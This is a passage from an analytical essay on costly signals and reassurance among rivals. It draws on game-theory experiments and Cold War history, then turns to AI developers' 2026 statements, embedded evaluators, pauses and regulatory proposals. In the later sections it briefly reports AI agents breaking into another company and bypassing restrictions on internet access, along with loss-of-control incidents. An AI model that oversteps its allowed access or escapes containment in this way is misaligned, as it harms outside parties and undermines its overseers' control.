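| Trust | Weight 0.2 to 0.6 | Weight 0.8 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Aggressive players sometimes copy the gesture | Types separate | Types separate | Everyone races |
| One half | Everyone restrains | Everyone restrains | Types separate | Types separate |
| Two thirds | Everyone restrains | Everyone restrains | Everyone restrains | Types separate |

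Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favour restraint. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and weight, two trustworthy players should always restrain in the main round.

The direction of the effects matched the model. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the opening round had an intermediate weight. As the weight rose, aggressive players stopped making the gesture at lower weights than trustworthy ones did, so the gesture became better evidence of trustworthiness. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the opening gestures at a weight of 0.2, and nearly 85 per cent at a weight of 2. Players' trust in their partners also rose more after a gesture at a higher weight.

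Players showed far less restraint than the model predicts. Averaged over the three levels of trust, both players in a trustworthy pair restrained in the main round just over 40 per cent of the time at the best weight, 0.6. With trust at two thirds, the highest rate was 54 per cent, in a condition where the model predicts 100. With trust at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to restrain together even at intermediate weights. Part of the shortfall arises because one nervous player is enough to make a pair fail. If players chose independently, a success rate of 54 per cent would mean that each restrained 73 per cent of the time.

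Many players were too pessimistic. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a trustworthy player would have earned more by opening with restraint, given how the other participants actually behaved. Trustworthy players still raced 43 per cent of the time in those conditions. For example, with trust at two thirds and a weight of 0.6, opening with restraint earned $0.91 on average, while opening with racing earned $0.65.

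Dislike of risk may explain some of this, but the players who raced also interpreted the evidence differently. When their partner opened with restraint, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had shown restraint themselves. The players who raced guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, and those who showed restraint did so 79 per cent of the time. Both partners chose at the same moment, so a player's own choice can't have affected their partner's, and the two groups should have learned the same amount from it. Practice didn't help either, since behaviour hardly changed over a session. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition some people have, not something the situation forces on everyone.

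Fearful players also change how large an opening gesture makes sense for everybody else. In this game, when trust is one third, the types separate if the opening weight is between 0.67 and 2. If 43 per cent of trustworthy players race anyway, the chance of meeting a restrained partner in the opening round falls from 33 to 19 per cent, and the usable range of weights drops to between 0.38 and 0.61. Yoder and Haynes saw a similar shift in preliminary trials at low trust, where reassurance worked best at smaller weights than the model had predicted. Rivals who suspect that some peaceful players are frightened should therefore begin with a smaller gesture than Kydd's equations imply.

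The results are consistent with Kydd's mechanism. The low success rate at low trust fits his equations, in which the usable range narrows as trust falls, but it doesn't fit his claim that any level of mistrust can be overcome.

The experiment was also an easy test in one respect, because being left behind did players little harm. A player whose rival raced ahead earned nothing, compared with 33 cents in a mutual race. The experiment didn't include a version where being left behind was a disaster and the threshold was 0.9, so the results don't show how much more fearful people would become.

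### Do observers notice what a signal costs?

Costly signals can fail if the sender understands them and the receiver doesn't. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, found this pattern in games about threats. Participants given a strong motive to stand firm were more likely to pay a sunk cost before threatening their opponent, as the theory predicts. But opponents were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. The game had a single equilibrium, in which only determined senders would pay, so receivers were ignoring information they could have used. They were also surprisingly ready to believe threats that cost nothing, which deterred 51 per cent of receivers in an online version and 56 per cent in a laboratory version at MIT.

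A later study suggests that the size of the cost matters. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, surveyed 1,707 American adults about an imaginary dispute in which one country threatens war unless another withdraws from a piece of territory. Each respondent read about one of the four kinds of costly signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

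| Kind of signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Ratings were slightly lower with a small cost, but the difference could have been due to chance. Respondents knew how high the scale went, so they may have taken a cost of 2 as a sign that the country wasn't willing to accept a higher one. Fearon had suggested that half-hearted signals might have this effect. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands raised credibility, but the difference between high and zero instalment costs was too small to be statistically reliable.

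Reducible costs were the exception. Paying even 2 made a country more credible when it would get the 2 back by keeping its word, and paying 10 made it more credible still. This is encouraging for the bonds and deposits that theorists favour, because people seem to understand a refundable stake without having it explained.

Comparisons between kinds of signal need caution, though. A signal that costs nothing should be equally convincing whatever it is called, but the ratings in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference must come mostly from the wording, and it is almost three times as large as the whole effect of tying hands. Comparisons within a row are safer because only the numbers change. The respondents were also judging a threat between two unnamed countries and had nothing of their own at risk, whereas a reassuring signal has to persuade people who would suffer if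 they believed it wrongly.

People who trust a promise more because it took effort to send may be wrong to do so. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, varied how much effort it took to send a promise. Recipients trusted the senders of more laborious promises more often, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients didn't say they believed those senders were more trustworthy. People may respond to visible effort out of courtesy or a sense of obligation, even if it isn't evidence of trustworthiness. A developer that wanted its rivals to relax could exploit this by making its gestures look laborious.

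Lang et al. found better evidence that costly signals can reveal intentions. In four studies with 1,440 Americans, groups competed for resources and each member decided how much to contribute to their group. Groups of people who had chosen to send a costly signal were more cooperative and would have won most contests against other groups. This advantage disappeared when the experimenters assigned people to send the signal, so cooperative people had been more likely to choose the signal, and sending it had not made them more cooperative.

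Lang et al. also found that cheap signals sorted cooperators better than expensive ones. This seems to conflict with Quek's survey, but Quek's respondents judged a signal that a country had already sent, while Lang et al. let people decide whether to send one. An expensive signal may be convincing and still sort people poorly, because too few cooperators are willing to pay for it. Yoder and Haynes found the same pattern at their highest weights, where restraint was strong evidence of trustworthiness but trustworthy players seldom showed it.

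### Promises that cost nothing

The formal models give different results for cheap talk, and in Baliga and Sjöström's it works only through an elaborate pattern of messages. In the laboratory, talk can work for a simpler reason. Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, in *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, compared free messages with costly ones between players who didn't know each other's type. Costly messages were more persuasive, as theory predicts, but players sent free ones more often, and some kept their promises though nothing obliged them to. As a result, players who wanted to coordinate reached the good outcome more often, and earned more, when messages were free.

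This is missing from the models, which assume that nobody minds breaking a promise. If even a fifth of the players who would otherwise cheat feel bound by their promises, then promises change behaviour as well as beliefs. It is less clear that organizations feel bound this way. The person who makes a company's promise may not control whether the company keeps it, and a new chief executive or government may feel no personal obligation to honour a predecessor's promise.

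### Who gets reassured

In a Bayesian model, two observers who see the same gesture and agree on how each type behaves should change their trust in the same direction. The cancelled weapons project in the earlier example raised one observer's trust from 0.7 to 0.90. It should raise a more doubtful observer's trust from 0.2 to 0.5, so the two would still disagree, but by less.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) found the opposite pattern in American opinion about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal, so the signal drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

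Some of this polarization could be rational. After the same gesture, an observer whose trust is 0.5 should raise it by 30 percentage points, to 0.8, but one who starts at 0.05 should raise it by only 12. Even a perfect reasoner who starts out extremely suspicious is hard to persuade. Whatever the cause, a government that wants to join a slowdown must persuade its own hawks, and a rival's gesture may convince only the people who already favoured restraint.

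People also seem to believe signs of hostility more readily than signs of goodwill. In the survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, American respondents took the mobilization of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. The paper attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad news.

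Giving more weight to hostile acts than to conciliatory ones isn't always a mistake. If peaceful states rarely mobilize but aggressive ones often stage withdrawals, a careful observer should learn more from a mobilization than from a withdrawal. But the habit would still be damaging in a mutual slowdown. One suspicious chip purchase could outweigh months of visible restraint, and the buyer would need a much larger gesture to repair the harm.

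The identity of the rival matters too, even when the payoffs are the same. In *War or Peace* (2017), 115 students from the United States, 106 from China and 99 from Japan played a game for money in which either of two players could strike first. Chinese and Japanese students struck each other, and Americans, more often than they struck people from their own country. In a second study, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews that presented economic ties between the United States and China in a better or worse light. Those who saw the favourable version struck Chinese partners less often, but their behaviour towards Japanese partners didn't change. Most strikes in these games were defensive, which fits the spiral model. The second study also suggests that trust between rivals can depend on news coverage that neither controls.

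### Does it help to see the other side's view?

If spirals come from failing to notice that one's own arms look threatening, imagining how they look to the other side should help. Kertzer, with Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, tested this in parallel experiments in China and the United States. Taking the rival's perspective could make people more or less hostile, depending on what they already believed.

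That result makes sense when the rival's type is in doubt. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fear and may want to calm it, while someone who thinks it is aggressive will imagine its ambitions, perhaps more vividly than before. Perspective-taking adds no evidence about which belief is right, so it can strengthen whichever one a person started with. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of risks in relying on perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperceptions.

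These experiments suggest that explaining the spiral model to officials would help in some cases and backfire in others. Exchanging facts, such as how much computing power each side is using, would at least give both sides evidence they could use to revise their beliefs.

### Retaliating when moves can go wrong

Tit-for-tat does badly when players misread each other, and one remedy is to retaliate only after two apparent violations. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested how people cope with errors by having them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move.

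People used a wide variety of strategies. They cooperated much more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't punish a first apparent betrayal. Many were also forgiving, and tried to restore cooperation after punishing.

So patience worked, as the theory suggests it should when errors are common, and people adopted it without instruction. But the experiment posed an easier problem than rivals usually face, because both players saw the moves that resulted, and a player whose move the computer had reversed knew it. That player could understand why its partner was retaliating and wait for the punishment to pass. The success of lenient strategies here is therefore weak evidence on whether people would escape the conflict trap that Acemoglu and Wolitzky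 describe, where misreadings are private. Lenient players also lost little in these games, because an unpunished betrayal gave the cheat no lasting lead.

### From students to cabinets and boards

Yoder and Haynes think that their results with students, if anything, understate how well the model works, because policymakers have more experience of such situations and may reason more carefully about them. This is plausible but unproven. They cite an earlier study in which military officers made different choices from students and responded differently to uncertainty, but that study used realistic scenarios instead of an abstract game.

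The most direct evidence about leaders comes from Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, who surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how determined these politicians thought a country was, as they did for the Israeli public. Elected leaders therefore seem to take costly signals into account. But the survey asked about a country's willingness to fight, and calling a signal credible in a survey is easier than cutting one's own forces because of it.

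Leaders also seldom decide alone. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. First impressions may influence small groups more than any later signal, costly or not. This finding matters most for a slowdown because cabinets and boards of directors are small groups.

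Slow learning can increase the number of gestures needed to build trust. Suppose that a board watching a rival cancel weapons projects has a trust threshold of 0.9 and raises its trust only half as far as it should under Bayes's rule. Its trust rises from 0.7 to 0.80 after the first cancellation, 0.87 after the second and 0.92 after the third. The rival must then make three gestures when one would be enough in the model, and it may give up after the first if the board does not reciprocate.

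Fear among peaceful players does even more harm when the loss from being left behind is severe. In the earlier example of Kydd's game with that loss and trust at 0.7, suppose 43 per cent of trustworthy players raced throughout, the same share as in the opening round at Purdue. The usable range of weights would shrink from 0.62–1.05 to 0.20–0.24. Even if the rivals found a weight in that range, only 16 per cent of pairings would end in mutual restraint, instead of 49 per cent.

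Real developers differ from the students in ways that could raise or lower this figure. They can talk, hire analysts and study a rival for years, whereas the students knew nothing about their partners except a probability. They also stand to lose far more than 33 cents, and a chief executive who wrongly trusts a rival may not get another chance.

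## The record: Cold War rivals and AI developers

Experimenters can assign players their types, but historians have to infer a government's type from its archives, often decades later. Anyone judging today's AI developers has little more than their public conduct to go on.

### What Gorbachev gave up

Kydd used his model of costly gestures to interpret the policies of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next five years Gorbachev made a series of concessions, most of which the United States did not match.

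| Soviet move | What it gave up | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 to February 1987 | About 18 months of weapons testing | Kept testing |
| Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), December 1987 | 1,846 missiles | Gave up 846 missiles |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, May 1988 to February 1989 | The troops protecting an allied government | Kept arming the Afghan resistance |
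| Military cuts announced in December 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Spent months reviewing its policy |
| No use of force as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, 1989 | Control of its European allies | Offered to ease trade restrictions |

Kydd's logic explains why the later moves were better evidence than the first. An aggressive state could stop testing for a while and then start again, as the Soviet Union did. Such a state would have been much less willing to give up the tanks it needed for a surprise attack in Europe, or the countries it would have attacked from.

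Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up missiles and accepted inspections. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, single out the Oka among the advanced missiles that the Soviet military lost. The Soviet government put the Oka's range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, so Gorbachev had grounds for keeping it. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Soviet side also made most of the proposals in the 1987 talks for deeper cuts and even more intrusive inspections. Inspections still left some risk, and Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, treat the treaty as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability.

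American beliefs changed, but not at the same time as the concessions. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and in Moscow in May 1988, before the two largest concessions, he said that he no longer saw it that way. His successor, George Bush, was publicly cautious about Soviet change in May 1989, five months after Gorbachev announced the troop cuts. If the size of a gesture determined how much it reassured people, Bush should have been easier to convince than Reagan. Reagan had met Gorbachev at four summits, and the model does not account for what he learned there.

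American cooperation also does not prove that the Americans trusted Gorbachev. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on how each side read the other's intentions between 1985 and 1990, examines whether leaders were confident that their counterparts were benign or still uncertain. They could have cooperated while uncertain, as long as their trust exceeded the threshold. The threshold may also have fallen, because a weaker Soviet Union could do less harm by exploiting American restraint. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.5, an American government whose trust in Gorbachev stayed at 0.6 would have switched from racing to restraint.

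Economic decline is the best-known rival explanation. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race, even an aggressive leader might have made the same cuts. Suppose an American official began with trust of 20 per cent and then saw four concessions. If a trustworthy Soviet Union had an 80 per cent chance of making each one and an aggressive one had a 20 per cent chance, the official's trust should have risen to 98 per cent. If the chances were 90 and 60 per cent because both types were short of money, it should have risen to only 56 per cent. Even 56 per cent is too high if the same shortage of money explains all four concessions, because the calculation treats them as independent evidence.

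Lack of money explains the tank cuts better than it explains the offers of inspection, which saved the Soviet Union very little. A related account credits the American arms build-up. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes Bush's 1992 claim that "peace through strength" had worked, but also cites denials by Gorbachev and two other senior Soviet figures, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin. All three had their own reasons to deny that American power had intimidated them. Seeing whether the Soviet Union rearmed once its economy recovered would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the country broke up in 1991.

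### A deadlock and a bluff

An earlier Soviet attempt at conciliation failed. In May 1955 the Soviet Union presented a disarmament plan that brought the two sides close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, according to Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. That month it also agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria, and in August it announced that it would cut its armed forces by 640,000. Under Osgood's plan, the United States should have replied with a concession, but in September the United States put its earlier disarmament proposals on hold.

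Evangelista concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time of the talks. The game was therefore what Oye calls Deadlock, although it looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides missed a chance to cooperate. The Soviet gestures may have been credible, but they had no chance of success because they offered the American government something it didn't want.

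Evangelista also rejects the assumption that each government was a single player. Domestic pressure to arm mattered, and he argues that a theory of reciprocity has to connect a government's bargaining strategy with the political coalitions behind it. Soviet politics also distorted outsiders' beliefs about Soviet strength. Supporters of arms control in Moscow often had to tell their critics that the country was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts believed them, although the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States at the time.

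Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production did the same thing on a larger scale. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that this estimate implied. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

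The bluff sped up the American build-up, but exposing it may have been dangerous too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced publicly that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba. Some historians think he wanted to make up cheaply for a weakness that was now public. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power similarly arms once inspectors have shown it to be weak. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so it is unclear how much the disclosure mattered.

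Such cases can illustrate the models but are weak tests of them. All three come from one rivalry. Gorbachev's concessions also attract attention because they worked, while few people remember that the United States ignored his halt to nuclear testing. It is also hard to establish what each side believed. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, points out that states have incentives to manipulate their signals, and the policymakers who received them had to sort through conflicting information. One of the documents behind Evangelista's argument, a 1955 memorandum by the secretary of defense, remained largely secret until 1989, so until then a theorist could have modeled the talks as the wrong game.

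Kydd also published his model nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Someone who knows the outcome can always find payoffs and probabilities that produce it, as the two calculations of the official's trust show. A stronger test would fix those numbers before the next gesture and then check whether it had the predicted effect.

### Statements that cost nothing

The outcome among AI developers is still unknown. A rival can learn about a developer's intentions from an act only if the rival can observe it and an aggressive developer would have been less likely to do it. We can then judge what the act achieved by whether anyone responds with a similar act.

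In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that they would favour a pause if everyone paused. A trustworthy type in an assurance game has this preference, but an aggressive developer would also claim to have it, since nobody was about to meet the condition and the speaker gave up nothing by saying so.

Anthropic's change of policy the next month looks like a retreat from that position, but a trustworthy developer could have made the same change. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that wants to win will race, but so will one that wants mutual restraint and doesn't trust its rivals. Rivals could therefore learn little about Anthropic's type from the change. They did learn that they could no longer count on Anthropic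 to stop alone, and a pause that depends on Anthropic's own lead gives a close competitor little reason to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

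The letter didn't bind any company, and an employee of an aggressive developer could sign it at little risk once senior colleagues had. But it was more informative than an executive's remark because so many people inside rival companies publicly signed the same text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads through doubts about other people's doubts, so a public letter can do more to reduce it than the same opinions held privately. But the letter can't show whether the people who control the companies agree with their staff.

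Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. The public replies looked like reciprocation, but when every developer sends the same message and gives up nothing by sending it, the outcome is pooling, and nobody learns which of them mean it.

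Mark Zuckerberg's disagreement a few days later was more informative. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Joining the others would have been easy, so his refusal is some evidence that Meta would not match a slowdown. But Meta's leaders have taken different positions. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly against a "handover" of society to AI and called on researchers to depart from the default path.

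### Outsiders inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The promise was specific enough for a rival to copy, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same one. Inspection is riskier for a developer with something to hide, so letting the evaluators in would be better evidence that a developer can be trusted than the promise alone.

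Both companies have since given outside evaluators access, on very different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations. Two of them set out their own conditions, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

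| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Size or length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and handling of risk | Six people | Anthropic can ask it to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people, four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
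| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | It sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | Two planned assessments | The first covers a single training run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

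Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. If Anthropic asks METR to remove something, METR can disclose the request and explain whether it agrees.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was less convincing because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

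OpenAI's version falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

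Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot demand a deletion simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

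Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI tied it to a weaker promise, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The cautious state in Downs and Rocke's simulation likewise goes only halfway in answering a conciliatory move. But an aggressive developer that wanted to look cooperative while controlling what outsiders learned might offer the same terms, so rivals can't yet tell much from the programme.

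They may learn more from how OpenAI treats employees who talk to evaluators. In October it fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an inspection is less likely to find anything if employees are afraid to speak.

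Access doesn't guarantee detection either. When outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the researchers acknowledged in their report that these agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. A small team with a large volume of logs may not catch violations often enough to meet Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement.

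None of these evaluators has announced that it will check whether a developer has slowed down. They study whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could slow down together only if each could soon see the other's unreleased progress, which a report on deceptive models doesn't show. METR could in principle provide that information about Anthropic, where it has broad access. It also has an agreement or plans at both companies, so it might one day act as the neutral inspector that a mutual limit would need. It would then have to keep each company from learning the other's secrets, or even which of them was ahead.

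### Pauses after accidents and a pause by choice

OpenAI has stopped some of its work several times in 2026, mostly because it had lost control of its own systems. In August it announced that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access.

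These pauses slowed capability work, but they were weak signals to rivals. Even a developer that wants to win needs systems it can contain, and it has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. In November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both types of developer would have paused in those circumstances. The pauses would have been better evidence that OpenAI prefers restraint if it had continued them after fixing the problems, or had offered to extend them if its rivals stopped too.

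Anthropic's delay at the end of November is harder to classify. Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and emphasized that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees were following them, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

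This is the closest thing in the record to the opening round in Kydd's model. It takes time away from the activity that matters most to an aggressive developer, and moving staff is harder to reverse than a press release. It is also much weaker than a true opening round:

- Smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will recover part of the lost time.
- Rivals can't see the delay for themselves. They have Amodei's word, though METR's researchers are in a position to check it.
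- Anthropic gave its own standards of safety as the reason and did not make the delay depend on what anyone else did.
- Other motives are plausible. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, lists the other large developers' responses and statements from the same day. OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Neither announced a delay of its own. Anthropic's gesture may have been too small to notice or too easy to explain away, but its rivals also had only hours to respond, and a board can't reschedule a large training run that fast.

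A rival looking for proof that the delay was expensive for Anthropic would not have found it in the stock market. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public less than two weeks earlier, rose 16 per cent that day. Other news may explain the rise, since a brokerage recommended the shares and an index provider added them to its index on the same day.

### Who gains from the proposed rules?

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would bind everyone, including risk assessments, audits and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. One proposal would directly slow the advance of capabilities. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much stronger model, a developer could not use it to improve the next one. If a developer trained a new model every six months and would otherwise use each one immediately, a 90-day wait would keep it from using its best model for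 this research half the time. Since that research happens inside the company, only an inspector with broad access could tell whether the developer was complying.

OpenAI proposes a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as developers proved that their safeguards worked. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own results regularly. Publishing them would be unusual among the gestures of 2026 because it would disclose something about capability itself. But Pachocki concedes that companies calculate the score differently, which makes results hard to compare. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version of the same article with more detail on the replies, points out that OpenAI did not specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

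Critics think the calls for regulation are self-serving. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. An aggressive leader might well support such rules. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies whose models are the most powerful or close to it, but he leaves the cutoff to regulators, so smaller firms can't yet tell whether the rules would apply to them.

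The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits are a fixed cost, which weighs more on a small company. The waiting period would do the most harm to the developer that relies most on AI for its research, and Anthropic is one of the leaders in that. A developer that asks for a limit on its own main advantage gives better evidence of its intentions than one that asks for audits. But a developer still gives up little by supporting a law that Congress may never pass.

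Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that AI companies also have a financial reason to want a slowdown, because each generation of models costs far more than the last. If he is right, their calls for restraint are weaker evidence of goodwill but may be more believable as predictions, because a developer with a high cost of racing, *c*, is more likely to hold back whatever its motives. Suppliers have the opposite interest, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

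Competition law gives developers another reason to turn to the government. If rivals agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Until the question is settled, unilateral gestures are legally safer for companies, but they are also the hardest for rivals to interpret.

### Washington and Beijing

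The American government has so far declined to set the limits that its AI companies ask for. President Trump praised the companies for agreeing in the White House accord to police themselves. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new AI law. In November Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, though he also said the technology had some bad elements that people needed to watch.

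The usual argument against slowing down, that it would hand the lead to China, is a strong argument against stopping alone, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* accepted its premise. It works against a mutual slowdown only if China would not match American restraint, or if nobody could tell whether it had. The record can't show whether either is true, because the United States has not offered any restraint for China to match.

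Trump's statements don't reveal whether his government is an aggressive type or a trustworthy one that expects to be cheated. In the 1955 talks, the American government negotiated over a treaty it did not want, which suggests that a government's public position can hide its aims. The talks also suggest that domestic coalitions are worth watching. Today the largest developers, at least some of their staff and some members of Congress want limits, while the president, his adviser Sacks and the leading chip supplier resist them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. If her side gained power, American policy could change without any new evidence about China.

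The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) describes a second agreement, to set up a direct line for communicating about AI incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily, called the preparatory exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats describe almost any meeting in such terms, so the wording reveals little about what China would accept.

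In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying that its aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He did not list slowing development among them. Bessent also said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten understanding about the use of AI that neither side can check is cheap talk, even if both leaders meant it.

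Some Chinese academics are discussing a pause in the same conditional terms as American developers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together if the pause can be effectively verified, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The commentary does not commit the Chinese government, but it shows that the idea of a verified joint pause has reached a Chinese audience.

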